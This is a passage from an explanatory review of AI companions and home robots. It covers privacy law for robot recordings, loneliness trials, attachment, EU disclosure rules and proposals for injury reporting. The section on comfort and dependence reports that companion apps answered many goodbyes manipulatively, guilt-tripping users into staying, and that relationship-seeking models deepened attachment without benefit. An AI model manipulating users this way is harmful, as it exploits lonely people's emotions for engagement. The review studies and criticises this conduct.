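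People recorded by a robot without their agreement have some legal rights, though these can be hard to use. EU data protection law lets a recorded visitor ask a company what data it holds about them and, in many cases, have it deleted. The robot's owner is mostly exempt when the use is purely domestic. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this exemption doesn't cover a home camera filming a public street, and it probably wouldn't cover a robot that walks to the shops either. Perlo and colleagues point out that, in practice, someone who passes a robot in the street can't easily tell who controls the recording or how to opt out.

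But a robot that can't see people is more likely to walk into them, and phones and doorbells already record much of daily life. Makers could better protect privacy by processing images inside the robot and discarding them immediately, but that would also destroy evidence of accidents. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that keep the minutes before an accident, though they accept that hackers could steal these recordings too. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep certain safety data for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. Keeping the data for a year would satisfy both, though Perlo and colleagues see a contradiction between them.

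### Comfort, dependence and influence

Recent trials of AI companions have mostly tested chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a short conversation with a companion program reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another study, the benefit recurred over a week of daily use.

Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The voices at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also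 had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people were better off with one.

In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with users. Over a month, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed growing signs of attachment to them and a stronger intention to seek AI company in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health. This is consistent with De Freitas's result, since a chat can cheer someone up every evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month.

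A company that earns money from attention has a motive to encourage attachment. In another 2025 study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the responses were manipulative, such as those that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such responses kept people chatting longer.

It is much less clear whether a body strengthens these effects. In the most informative trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave 415 people with dementia in Australia either Paro, a robot seal, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. The working robot held people's attention better, but it did little more for their mood or agitation than the switched-off one. Much of the comfort may therefore come from having something soft to hold. People with dementia may respond differently from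 the adults in the chatbot trials, and Paro can't hold a conversation.

A body can also make losing an AI companion harder. In late 2024 the maker of Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers. Parents had to explain to their children why a robot they saw as a friend would no longer answer, even though it was still in the bedroom.

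The gap Perlo and colleagues found on attachment has partly closed, though mainly for chatbots. New York requires companion services to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and California requires similar reminders for minors. But reminders alone are unlikely to prevent attachment, because the people in Fang's trial and the users who mourned GPT-4o already knew they were using a chatbot.

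China is going further. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* describes ministry guidelines from earlier in 2026 under which developers must not optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard, not yet adopted, that would bar humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence and let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

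### Whether people must be told

The EU AI Act requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, an exception that the European Commission's guidelines interpret narrowly. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* lists realistic avatars in immersive settings and robot pets that mimic real animals among the products that need a disclosure. A computer-controlled character in a single-player game doesn't need one. An agent acting for somebody else must also identify that person or business.

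Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* says that a vague label such as "your assistant" isn't enough to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and that systems aimed at children or older people should repeat the disclosure. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but breaking the rules themselves can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

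These rules work well for avatars but badly for surrogates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes an exception for AI tools that "merely assist a human representative who delivers the final response". This suits a call-centre worker who reads a suggested answer and decides whether to use it. A surrogate who repeats every word from an earpiece also delivers the response, but the program makes the decisions. A company could argue that the exception applies, and a court could reasonably disagree. The Act's duty to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio wouldn't help, because the mark is lost when a person says the words aloud.

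People often speak words supplied by others, which is one argument against requiring human surrogates to disclose that an AI is supplying theirs. Actors, spokespeople and interpreters do it for a living, and some people with speech difficulties rely on software to finish their sentences. A rule that covered every suggested phrase would burden them for little benefit.

Listeners usually know what an actor or interpreter is doing, but someone on a date or in a job interview assumes that the other person means what they say, and decides what to reveal on that basis. Corti and Gillespie's participants rarely guessed that a chatbot was supplying the words, so they had no reason to protect themselves by asking. A rule could require disclosure only when a program chooses most of the words and the listener would reasonably assume that the speaker did. This would exempt call centres and interpreters.

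### Counting injuries and following users for longer

Calculating an injury rate requires counting incidents and measuring how long robots spend near people. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A similar rule for robots could also cover near misses and require companies to report whether a programmed routine, a language model or a remote operator was in control. A year without injuries would be weak evidence of safety unless many robots were in use. If 3,000 robots worked among the public for a year without hurting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury a year for every 1,000 robots.

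Makers could settle part of the privacy dispute by publishing how often their staff looked through customers' cameras and whether the household had approved each session. Independent auditors would have to check the access logs, since companies have a reason to undercount.

To study attachment, researchers need trials that last at least a year and include a group with no AI companion. Other groups could get the same model as text, as a voice or in a robot, and one group could get the robot without the model. Researchers should also randomly assign each person a daily time limit, which Fang's trial did not do, and follow everyone for several months after taking the companion away. If higher limits made people lonelier, there would be a good case for restricting use. If they made no difference, heavy users were probably lonely to begin with, and restricting use could take away some of the little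 company they have.
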